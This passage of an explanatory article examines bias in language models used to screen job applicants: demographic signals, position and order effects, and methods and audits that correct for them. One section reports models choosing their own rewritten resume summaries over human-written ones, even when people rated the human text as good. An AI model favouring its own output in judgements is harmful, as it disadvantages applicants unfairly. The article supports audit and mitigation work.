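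Scores and rankings also differed by race. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly equal average scores to resumes with signals of Black identity (4.42) and Native American identity (4.43). But when it ranked five candidates together, the Black candidates' average place was 1.7 and the Native American candidates' was 4.3. All five models ranked the Native American candidates last on average, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had given them the highest scores of any group with added signals.

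If these rankings reflect the demographic signals, comparison can reverse a preference as well as enlarge it. But the two tests differed in more than format. The scoring test changed the signals on the same resume, while the ranking test used different resumes for different groups and combined five job descriptions into one. Some resumes may have suited that combined job better. The description of the ranking method also doesn't mention shuffling the resumes. If men's resumes often came first, position bias could account for part of the 89%.

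Wen and colleagues' tables also contain errors. GPT-4o's average places for men and women are 1.50 and 1.15, which should add up to 3 but come to 2.65. The scores for men's and women's names are identical for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in all ten fields, so one set was probably copied from the other. The reversal for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak evidence until someone repeats the test with the same resumes in both formats.

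### Anonymised resumes and two different ideals

The largest test of both formats found that comparison did not make these signals count for more. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models released in 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote a resume without a name for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore, then made 40 more versions of each resume by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Five versions suggested each combination of gender and ethnicity (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian). For example, Mandarin and a robotics club suggested a Chinese man, and Tamil and classical dance suggested an Indian woman.

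Even without names, models identified the candidates' intended ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from their languages, and their intended gender nearly as well, mainly from activities, volunteering and hobbies.

In the comparison test, each model compared each of the 40 versions with the resume without added details, in both orders. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. In the scoring test, each model rated every resume alone from 1 to 100, and Tan and colleagues counted how often each group reached the highest score for the job. The table shows the averages over the 18 models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

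| Measure | Comparison | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst group | 0.065 (0.043–0.088) | 0.063 (0.048–0.079) |
| Distance from the ideal | 0.201 (0.097–0.314) | 0.702 (0.586–0.804) |

The gaps between groups are almost equal. Scoring seems to be much further from the ideal, but the two ideals have different requirements.

In comparison, the ideal is a 50% win rate for the resumes with added details. The distance is

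|average win rate − 0.5| / 0.5,

so 0.201 means that a typical model was about ten percentage points away from 50%. The model can reach the ideal by declaring ties, and it can also reach it by making errors that cancel out. If it wrongly picks the detailed resume in half of the pairs and wrongly rejects it in the other half, the distance is zero.

In scoring, the ideal is that all 41 resumes for a job get the same score. Deviations from this ideal can't cancel out, because no group can reach the top score more than 100% of the time. If 40 resumes score 78 and one scores 79, only that one reaches the top, so a one-point difference on a 100-point scale puts the model almost as far from the ideal as possible. The 0.702 is evidence that resumes that should have tied often got different scores, but not that scoring was three and a half times as unfair as comparison.

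The gaps between groups aren't on exactly the same scale either. In the comparison test, the groups never met one another, only the version without details. In occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women, Chinese candidates beat that version 64.8% of the time and Indian candidates 58.0%. The Bradley–Terry model can estimate what would happen in a direct contest. The odds of winning are 0.648 / 0.352 = 1.84 for the Chinese candidates and 0.580 / 0.420 = 1.38 for the Indian ones, so

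P(Chinese candidate beats Indian candidate) = 1.84 / (1.84 + 1.38) ≈ 0.57.

A 6.8-point gap against a shared opponent corresponds to a gap of about 14 points in a direct contest (57% to 43%), which is close to the gap between women and men in Rozado's test. The gap between groups that Tan and colleagues found is therefore not clearly smaller than Rozado's, even though they allowed ties.

In scoring, a gap of a few percentage points can also be a large relative difference. Qwen 3 8B gave the top score in only 11.1% of cases on average across groups, with a gap of 3.6 percentage points between the best and worst groups. If the groups were spread evenly around the average, the best would have received the top score in about 13% of cases and the worst in about 9%. The best group would then be roughly 40% more likely than the worst to make a shortlist limited to top scorers.

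The other results are mixed. The models' rankings of the groups agreed more closely when the models compared resumes than when they scored them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.73 for comparison and 0.48 for scoring, so comparison may bring out a shared preference more clearly. But the gender gap was more consistent under scoring, where men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, whereas under comparison they did so only among Chinese and Caucasian candidates.

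Some of the added details could matter to an employer: a robotics club may suggest technical interest, and Mandarin is useful in many jobs in Singapore even when the advertisement doesn't list it. To rule out the effect of clubs and hobbies, Tan and colleagues had four of the models compare resumes that differed only in a line listing languages. The version with Chinese languages won most often in all four, but the gap between groups ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5-mini, the Chinese version beat the resume with no languages line 89% of the time, though much of that advantage could come from listing any languages at all.

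### When a model compares its own writing

A resume can also reveal which model helped write it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports a much stronger preference for this signal than any of the studies found for gender or ethnicity. The researchers had several language models rewrite only the summary at the top of 2,245 resumes that people had written before chatbots became common. Each model then chose between the original and its own version.

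Six of the larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, picked their own version more than 96% of the time. The small Llama 3.2 1B did so 48% of the time. Better writing could explain some of the preference, so the researchers adjusted for style and measures of text quality. They measured bias as the chance of a model choosing its own version minus the chance of it choosing the other one. After the adjustment, bias ranged from 68% to 88% across the main models. A bias of 68% means the model chose its own version 84% of the time.

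People also judged some of the pairs. Even when they rated the human-written summary at least as good as the model's, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model chose their own version every time. The test was small, with only 30 pairs for each model.

The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. According to the abstract, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries. The introduction gives a range of 15% to 68%.

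Self-preference has been measured only in pairwise choices, so we can't tell whether comparison strengthens the bias. It might, since an attractive style swayed direct comparisons far more than individual scores in Tripathi and colleagues' test. But in Privacy International's test, the CV written by ChatGPT also got higher scores. If the products in that test judge each CV alone, a preference for machine-written text does not depend on comparison with a human-written CV.

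### Created, revealed or only converted into wins

Comparison might create a preference that the model doesn't have when it sees one candidate at a time. It might instead reveal a preference that individual scores are too coarse to show, or leave the preference unchanged and convert each small lead into a win. An employer could find a hidden preference by using finer scores in an audit, but no audit of individual scores would detect one that exists only in comparison.

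The evidence mostly suggests that comparison doesn't create the gender preference. In Rozado's study, models favoured women when choosing directly between candidates, and also, though only slightly, when scoring them individually. Most of the models in Gao and colleagues' experiment also favoured women when given only one profile at a time, so the preference doesn't require a man in the same prompt.

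In some cases, however, a signal matters only when the model compares candidates. In Valkanova and Yordanov's test, the gender of a weaker third candidate affected which of the other two GPT-3.5 chose, which can't happen when the model sees one candidate. The freelancer rankings may be another example. Rounding is a poor explanation for the tiny name effects in Hoffmann and colleagues' scores, because they averaged scores for thousands of different profiles. Even a small preference would have pushed some of those profiles up to the next score and raised the average. If names really did count for more in the ranking, comparison probably contributed. This is uncertain because the direction of the effect is missing and the result could be random error.

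A forced choice turns any small lead into a complete win, so allowing ties should reduce this effect. Castleman and colleagues' results fit this. Models that could abstain chose all four groups about equally often when names were the only signal. Tan and colleagues also allowed ties but still found gaps, perhaps because four kinds of cultural detail are a stronger signal than a name, or because models treated some of the details as qualifications.

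On the simplest assumptions, conversion explains about half of Rozado's result. Whole-number scores could explain the rest by hiding real differences, as they did for GPT-5 in Landesberg's test of chatbot answers. Tan and colleagues' results also suggest this, because they scored out of 100 instead of ten and found gaps about as large in the scores as in direct comparisons.

A general preference for women can't be the whole explanation. In the later study of 24 situations, Rozado had twenty models choose one man or one woman for a benefit or a harm. Women received the benefit in 56.4% of cases, or 54.1% when the prompt had names but no gender field. If the models simply favoured women, they should have chosen men for harms, such as layoffs and evictions, about as often as they chose women for benefits, but they did so in only 51.3% of cases. The only harmful situation with a clear gap was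 deciding who was at fault in a relationship, where models blamed men more often. The order effect was also weak or absent in the harmful choices, so the candidates in those situations may have differed more clearly, which would reduce the influence of both gender and order.

In the same study, ethnicity had little effect on forced choices. When the prompt included an ethnicity field, models chose white candidates very slightly less often for benefits. When only names signaled ethnicity, they chose candidates from the four groups about equally often. This suggests that comparison does not turn every visible difference into a preference.

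For gender, the most likely explanation is that many of these models slightly favoured women when the choice brought a benefit, that coarse scores hid much of this preference, and that forced choice turned it into wins for women. Comparison may also have strengthened the preference, but none of the studies checked this by having the same models score the same pairs finely enough to avoid ties, then comparing the win rates implied by those scores with the models' direct choices.

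## Can order effects be removed, and at what cost?

Comparing candidates can reveal differences that individual scores miss, so an employer may prefer to keep comparing them and correct for order. Order bias also looks easier to correct than most biases, because the employer's program sets the order of the resumes. The program can show the model the same resumes in another order and check whether the answer changes.

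### Shuffling, instructions and swapping

Shuffling the resumes before each prompt requires no extra model calls, but as Yin and colleagues point out, it only changes who benefits from the bias. If the model favours the first of two resumes, shuffling gives both candidates an equal chance of being first, but the one who comes first may still get the job because of the order.

Telling the model to ignore order also adds almost no cost, but it seems to do little. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly. The spread in its accuracy, depending on whether the right answer was A, B, C or D, rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points. Having the model reason step by step reduced the spread only to 4.5.

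Reasoning helped much more in a newer test by a different team. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, had Llama 3.1 8B choose between two chatbot answers. After swapping their order, the model chose the same winner in 25% of pairs when it answered directly and in 68% when it reasoned first.

The usual next step is to run every pair in both orders and give each candidate half a point if the answers conflict. Suppose a model always picks the first resume. For the water utility's three applicants, the program sends six prompts, every pair ties, and Calloway, Berger and Ostrow each finish with one point. The result would be the same if one of them were perfect for the job and the other two had no relevant experience, so the utility learns nothing about merit from the six calls it paid for. If the program then breaks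 the tie by application date, the ranking still depends on order, now the order in which the candidates applied.

Averaging the model's probabilities across both orders can preserve information that averaging its choices loses. Suppose the model gives Calloway a probability of 0.8 when she comes first and Berger 0.9 when he comes first. It picks the first resume both times, so averaging its choices produces a tie. Berger's average probability, however, is (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55, so he wins narrowly. This only works if the interface provides the probabilities.

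Swapping the order leaves more pairs unresolved for some models than for others. On the same chatbot answers, Qwen3 8B changed its verdict in 44% of pairs and Qwen3 32B in 17%. Stable verdicts can also be wrong. Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict in both orders in 83.4% of pairs, but the correct verdict in both orders in only 70.3%, so about one in six of its stable verdicts was wrong.

### Averaging over many orders

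For lists, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, proposed permutation self-consistency. The program shuffles the list, asks for a ranking, and repeats this with new shuffles and the same instructions. It then finds the central ranking, the one that disagrees with the collected rankings on the fewest pairs in total. Suppose three shuffles produce these rankings:

- Calloway, Berger, Ostrow
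- Berger, Calloway, Ostrow
- Berger, Ostrow, Calloway

Berger beats Calloway in two of the three, Calloway beats Ostrow in two, and Berger beats Ostrow in all three. The central ranking is therefore Berger, Calloway, Ostrow.

Fifteen applicants can be listed in 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, different orders. Trying them all at one call per second would take about 41,000 years, so the program has to use a sample. If it repeatedly moves the top resume to the bottom, fifteen orders are enough to put every applicant in every position once, but the resumes keep almost the same neighbours. For this reason, the 2026 study by Zheng and colleagues added a reversed order to its four rotations of multiple-choice options.

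Tang and colleagues used 20 random orders. When sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value, agreement with the correct order (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.64 to 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.84 to 0.90 for GPT-4. Gains on search results were smaller, at 2% and 5% on average. Five orders gave about two thirds of the benefit of 20.

Tang and colleagues also prove that the central ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows. The proof assumes that every output orders at least some pairs correctly and that its other errors are random. Some errors in hiring are not random. If a model marks down candidates with a certain name or is influenced by a decoy, it may do so in every order, and averaging won't remove the error.

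Averaging rankings over several shuffled orders still reduces order effects in newer models, but only partly. Bito and colleagues averaged rankings from three shuffles of 25 films or books. Two averaged rankings of the same items disagreed on 10% to 14% of pairs, compared with 15% to 21% for single rankings. Disagreement fell further, to between 8% and 12%, with a slower method in which the model repeatedly picks the best remaining item from a freshly shuffled list. That method needs 25 calls, which must run one after another.

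Employers care more about who makes the shortlist than about the full ranking. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the order of search results affects which ones are kept. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, scored 20 passages per prompt, and the program kept those that scored above a fixed cut-off. The passages were then shuffled and scored again. The overlap between the two selections, calculated as the number of passages kept both times divided by the number kept at least once, averaged 0.44. Averaging scores over ten orders raised it to 0.71. For two shortlists of ten candidates, that would mean about eight names in common instead of about six.

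GPT-5.4, a commercial model from March 2026, reached the same 0.71 with a single order. It also gave equal scores to nearly half of all pairs of candidates. Standard sorting programs often leave tied items in their input order, so that order can affect the ranking even if it doesn't affect the model's scores. In one test, another model answered questions using GPT-5.4's five top-scoring passages. Reordering the passages changed the answer 20% of the time when ties kept their input order, but only 9% of the time when the tie-break ignored it. An employer can fix this for free by giving every applicant a random number on arrival and using it to break ties. The tie-break would still be arbitrary, but shuffling the list would not change it.

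### Dividing out a label's advantage

Averaging repeats its cost for every vacancy. Calibration measures the bias once and then corrects each answer. The best-known method is PriDe, from the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. It assumes that

observed probability of a label ∝ model's prior preference for the label × its real preference for the candidate.

To estimate the prior, PriDe takes a small sample of questions, for example 5%, and rotates the options so that each one carries each label once. It then averages the logarithm of each label's probability over the rotations. Because every option has carried every label, the options' merits contribute equally to all the averages, and any remaining difference comes from the labels. PriDe averages the resulting priors over the sample and divides the label probabilities on later questions by them.

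Suppose the model's priors are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

| Candidate | Observed | Prior | Observed / prior | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Calloway | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 33% |
| B: Berger | 0.39 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 45% |
| C: Ostrow | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 22% |

The correction moves Berger ahead of Calloway. Option A is also listed first, so the prior includes any position bias along with any label bias, and the method doesn't need to separate them.

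Correcting for order with an estimated prior assumes that the model's preference for a label stays the same whichever candidates are in the prompt. This is doubtful for resumes, because the models that Yin and colleagues tested favoured the first of two strong candidates and the second of two weak ones. A prior averaged over both kinds of pair could be close to neutral and correct almost nothing. A prior estimated only from strong pairs would worsen the bias against the first of two weak candidates.

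Results since 2023 are mixed. In the 2026 retest by Zheng and colleagues, the calibration method PriDe raised the share of pairs of chatbot answers in which Llama 3.1 8B kept the same winner when the order was swapped from 25% to 46%. For Qwen3 32B, the share rose only from 83% to 86%. On a harder set of answers, Llama's share fell from 35% to 16%. Frohmann and colleagues tested another calibration method and found no measurable improvement in which passages passed the cut-off.

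The best result on real resumes comes from Du and Liu, who used a simpler version. They averaged each label's probability over 100 lists in a fixed order, without rotation, and divided the label's probability by that average. This raised the first-choice rate of their plainly fine-tuned small model from 70% to 78%, but the untuned model gained less than one point. Skipping the rotation is safe only if good candidates are equally common in every position. If the best resumes usually came first, label A would have a high average because those candidates were better, and dividing by it would penalise them.

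Calibration also needs access to probabilities. GPT-3.5 didn't provide them in 2023, so the researchers drew 100 answers per question instead. Measuring the bias can also take many model calls. One method that Bito and colleagues tested moved a relevant item through every position in up to 150 lists, five times each. With 25 items per list, one of them relevant, that takes up to 18,750 calls before any real ranking is done.

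### Repeated sampling and human review

For pairs of candidates, Yin and colleagues recommend sampling repeatedly at temperature 1, the method that revealed fragile preferences in their own tests. The share of wins also shows how strong a preference is, with an 80 to 20 split indicating a stronger one than 60 to 40.

Weak preferences take many calls to detect. If we treat each answer as a coin toss, we need about 75 calls for an 80% chance of detecting a 66 to 34 preference at the usual 5% significance level. For a 57 to 43 preference, the size of two of the fragile preferences in the resume test, we need about 400. That may be practical for two finalists, but ten finalists form 45 pairs, which would take about 18,000 calls.

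The method fails when one position always wins, and it needs an interface that lets users set the temperature. Frohmann and colleagues used GPT-5.4 through an interface that didn't allow this. For lists, Tang and colleagues found that raising the temperature had little effect on quality, so shuffling matters more there.

The next table compares the amount of text each method uses for 15 applicants. It is based on the average lengths of job postings and resumes in Du and Liu's data, and excludes instructions and answers. The last column shows how many times an employer could score all 15 applicants individually with the same amount of text.

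| Procedure for 15 applicants | Calls | Tokens | Rounds of individual scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 1 | 18,600 | 0.8 |
| Five shuffled lists | 5 | 92,800 | 4 |
| Pick the best, remove, reshuffle | 14 | 149,400 | 6 |
| Fifteen rotations of the list | 15 | 278,400 | 12 |
| Twenty shuffled lists | 20 | 371,200 | 16 |
| Every pair in both orders | 210 | 583,800 | 25 |
| One pair, 400 times | 400 | 1,112,000 | 47 |

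Corrected comparison therefore has to beat individual scores averaged over many runs.

An employer can also have the program send unresolved pairs to a recruiter. A pair is unresolved if the model's answer is a tie or changes when the candidates are swapped. Yin and colleagues suggest using strong order effects as a trigger for human review. If the rates for chatbot answers applied to candidates, the recruiter would get about 8 of 45 pairs with Qwen3 32B and about 34 with Llama 3.1 8B, so using Llama would save little work. Closely matched finalists would probably produce more unresolved pairs. People show order effects too, so two recruiters should read each pair in opposite orders, without seeing the model's answers.

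Yin and colleagues add that a strong preference for the candidate listed first may mean that both candidates are good, and a preference for the one listed last may mean that both are weak. Different models switched between these preferences at different levels of candidate quality, so an employer would have to test this on resumes of known quality before relying on it.

### Training and separate encoding

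Training can make a model less sensitive to order, with no extra cost per vacancy. Frohmann and colleagues showed a model the same passages in two random orders and trained it to minimise

(score − target score)² + λ × (variance of the score across orders),

where λ sets the weight of consistency. Without the first term, the model could achieve perfect consistency by ignoring what the passages say. After training, the overlap between the sets that passed the cut-off was 0.84 with a single order, better than the 0.71 from averaging ten orders of the untrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.66. Ranking quality didn't suffer. The main training run took about 90 GPU-hours.

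The 2026 method from Zheng and colleagues rewards a model for choosing correctly and for making the same choice in both orders. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's consistency when comparing chatbot answers from 25% to 88%. The same kind of training without the consistency parts reached 81%, so most of the gain came from training on the task itself. On the harder set of answers, the full method reached only 58%.

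A redesigned model can remove order effects almost entirely. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) describes InvariRank, which gives all candidates the same position numbers, as Du and Liu's L3TR does, but blocks attention between them completely, so each score depends only on the shared instructions and that candidate. On lists of 25 films, rankings from different input orders had a tau of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for the same Llama model after ordinary fine-tuning. The tiny remaining order effect probably comes from rounding errors.

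Removing order effects lowered a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.85 to 0.82 for one model on films, and from 0.46 to 0.42 for another on books. Bito and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the candidates may discard useful comparisons. InvariRank learns from comparisons during training, but it ranks candidates by scoring each one individually within a single prompt.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed another compromise in *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models*. Their model gives each passage two scores, one based on the passage alone and one based on the whole list. Training pushes the list-based scores to agree with the passage-only scores about which of two passages is better. The final ranking uses only the list-based scores, so order can still affect it.

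Only Du and Liu tested their method on resumes. All of these methods need a model that the employer or vendor can retrain, which excludes most commercial models.

### When order harms a group

An order effect harms candidates at random if the list is shuffled, but if the list is sorted by a rule, the effect can harm the same people every time, and they may belong to the same group.

Alphabetical order is one such rule, and Du and Liu's test lists used it by default. It puts many Chinese applicants near the end, because they have surnames such as Wang, Xu, Yang and Zhang. Someone called Zhang who applies to thirty employers with the same software would be near the end of all thirty lists, whereas shuffling would even out their positions. Arrival time can have a similar effect. If employees tell their friends about a vacancy on the first day, and most employees belong to one group, that group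 will probably fill the first places.

Suppose the model selects 30% of applicants from the first half of a list and 20% from the second half, and two equally large groups are equally qualified. If 70% of group A but only 30% of group B are in the first half, the selection rates are

A: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 20% = 27%

B: 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 20% = 23%.

With a random order, both would be 25%. Shuffling is free and stops order from systematically favouring a group, but it doesn't make an individual decision more accurate.

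Sorting candidates by an earlier score is the hardest case because it can improve accuracy. Du and Liu sorted resumes by how closely their wording matched the job posting, which put likely matches in the early positions that many models favour. The untuned small model's first-choice rate rose from 8% to 23%, and GLM-4-Plus's from 68% to 70%. But if the earlier score slightly underrates a group, its members start lower in the list, and the position effect disadvantages them further.

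### What a bias audit would show

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted the detailed rules in 2023. They cover rankings as well as scores and recommendations. The central measure is

impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category.

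For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

An order effect alone would not show up in these ratios. If a model always picks the first resume and the employer shuffles the list, every category has about the same selection rate. The ratios are then close to 1, which is an excellent audit result, even though merit played no part in the selection.

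In the alphabetical example, the ratio would be 23 / 27, or 0.85. The auditor would see a gap but couldn't tell whether it came from the resumes, the names or the order. The rules set no minimum ratio, and 0.85 is above the 0.8 that American agencies have traditionally used as a warning level. The gap could also disappear from the total if the model favours first place in strong pools and last place in weak ones, because a group near the end of the alphabet would lose in some vacancies and gain in others. The rules also allow an audit to combine data from several employers, who may sort their lists differently.

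An auditor would have to run the same candidates again in another order. The rules don't require this. They call for historical data and allow test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, but it doesn't prescribe a test for order effects. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, had postponed the Act's duties for recruitment systems to December 2, 2027.

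### Testing order, labels, names and pool separately

The usual swap test changes order and labels together, so a model can pass it without being robust to either change alone. After training by Zheng and colleagues (2026), Llama 3.1 8B kept the same winner in 87% of pairs on one set of answers when both changed, but in only 63% when just the labels changed and 67% when just the order changed. The model had learned to handle the combination it saw in training, so a useful test changes order and labels separately.

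| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | nothing | the whole prompt | answers that change anyway |
| Order | the places of the resumes | each resume's label and name | winners that change |
| Labels | the labels | places and names | winners that change |
| Names | the names on the resumes | places and labels | winners that change, within and between groups |
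| Pool | one weaker candidate, replaced by another | everyone else's place, label and name | changes among the others |

The repeat test comes first because its result is the baseline for all the others. For the order test, labels such as K and R are better than A and B, which suggest a sequence. The name test needs pairs of names from the same group as well as pairs from different groups, since a model can prefer one ordinary name to another. The pool test replaces a candidate because adding one would change the others' positions. It applies only to prompts with three or more candidates.

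The test resumes should include pairs in which one candidate is known to be better and pairs in which the two are equally good, at several levels of quality. The test should measure bias separately at each level, or opposite biases will cancel out. It should also use the employer's actual prompt, resume lengths and model version.

An employer needs about 384 candidate pairs to estimate a 10% rate of changed winners to within three percentage points. Testing every combination of order, labels and names takes eight prompts per pair, and running each prompt twice brings the total to 6,144 calls. That is about 17 million tokens at the lengths in Du and Liu's data.

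A model with good average accuracy still needs to be tested for order effects. Frohmann and colleagues trained five versions of one model whose ranking quality differed by at most 0.010, yet the overlap between the sets each version kept when the input was shuffled ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. In hiring, the equivalent measure is the number of names two shortlists share when only the order of the resumes changes. The same resumes can then be scored individually, at equal cost, to compare that format fairly with ranking them together.
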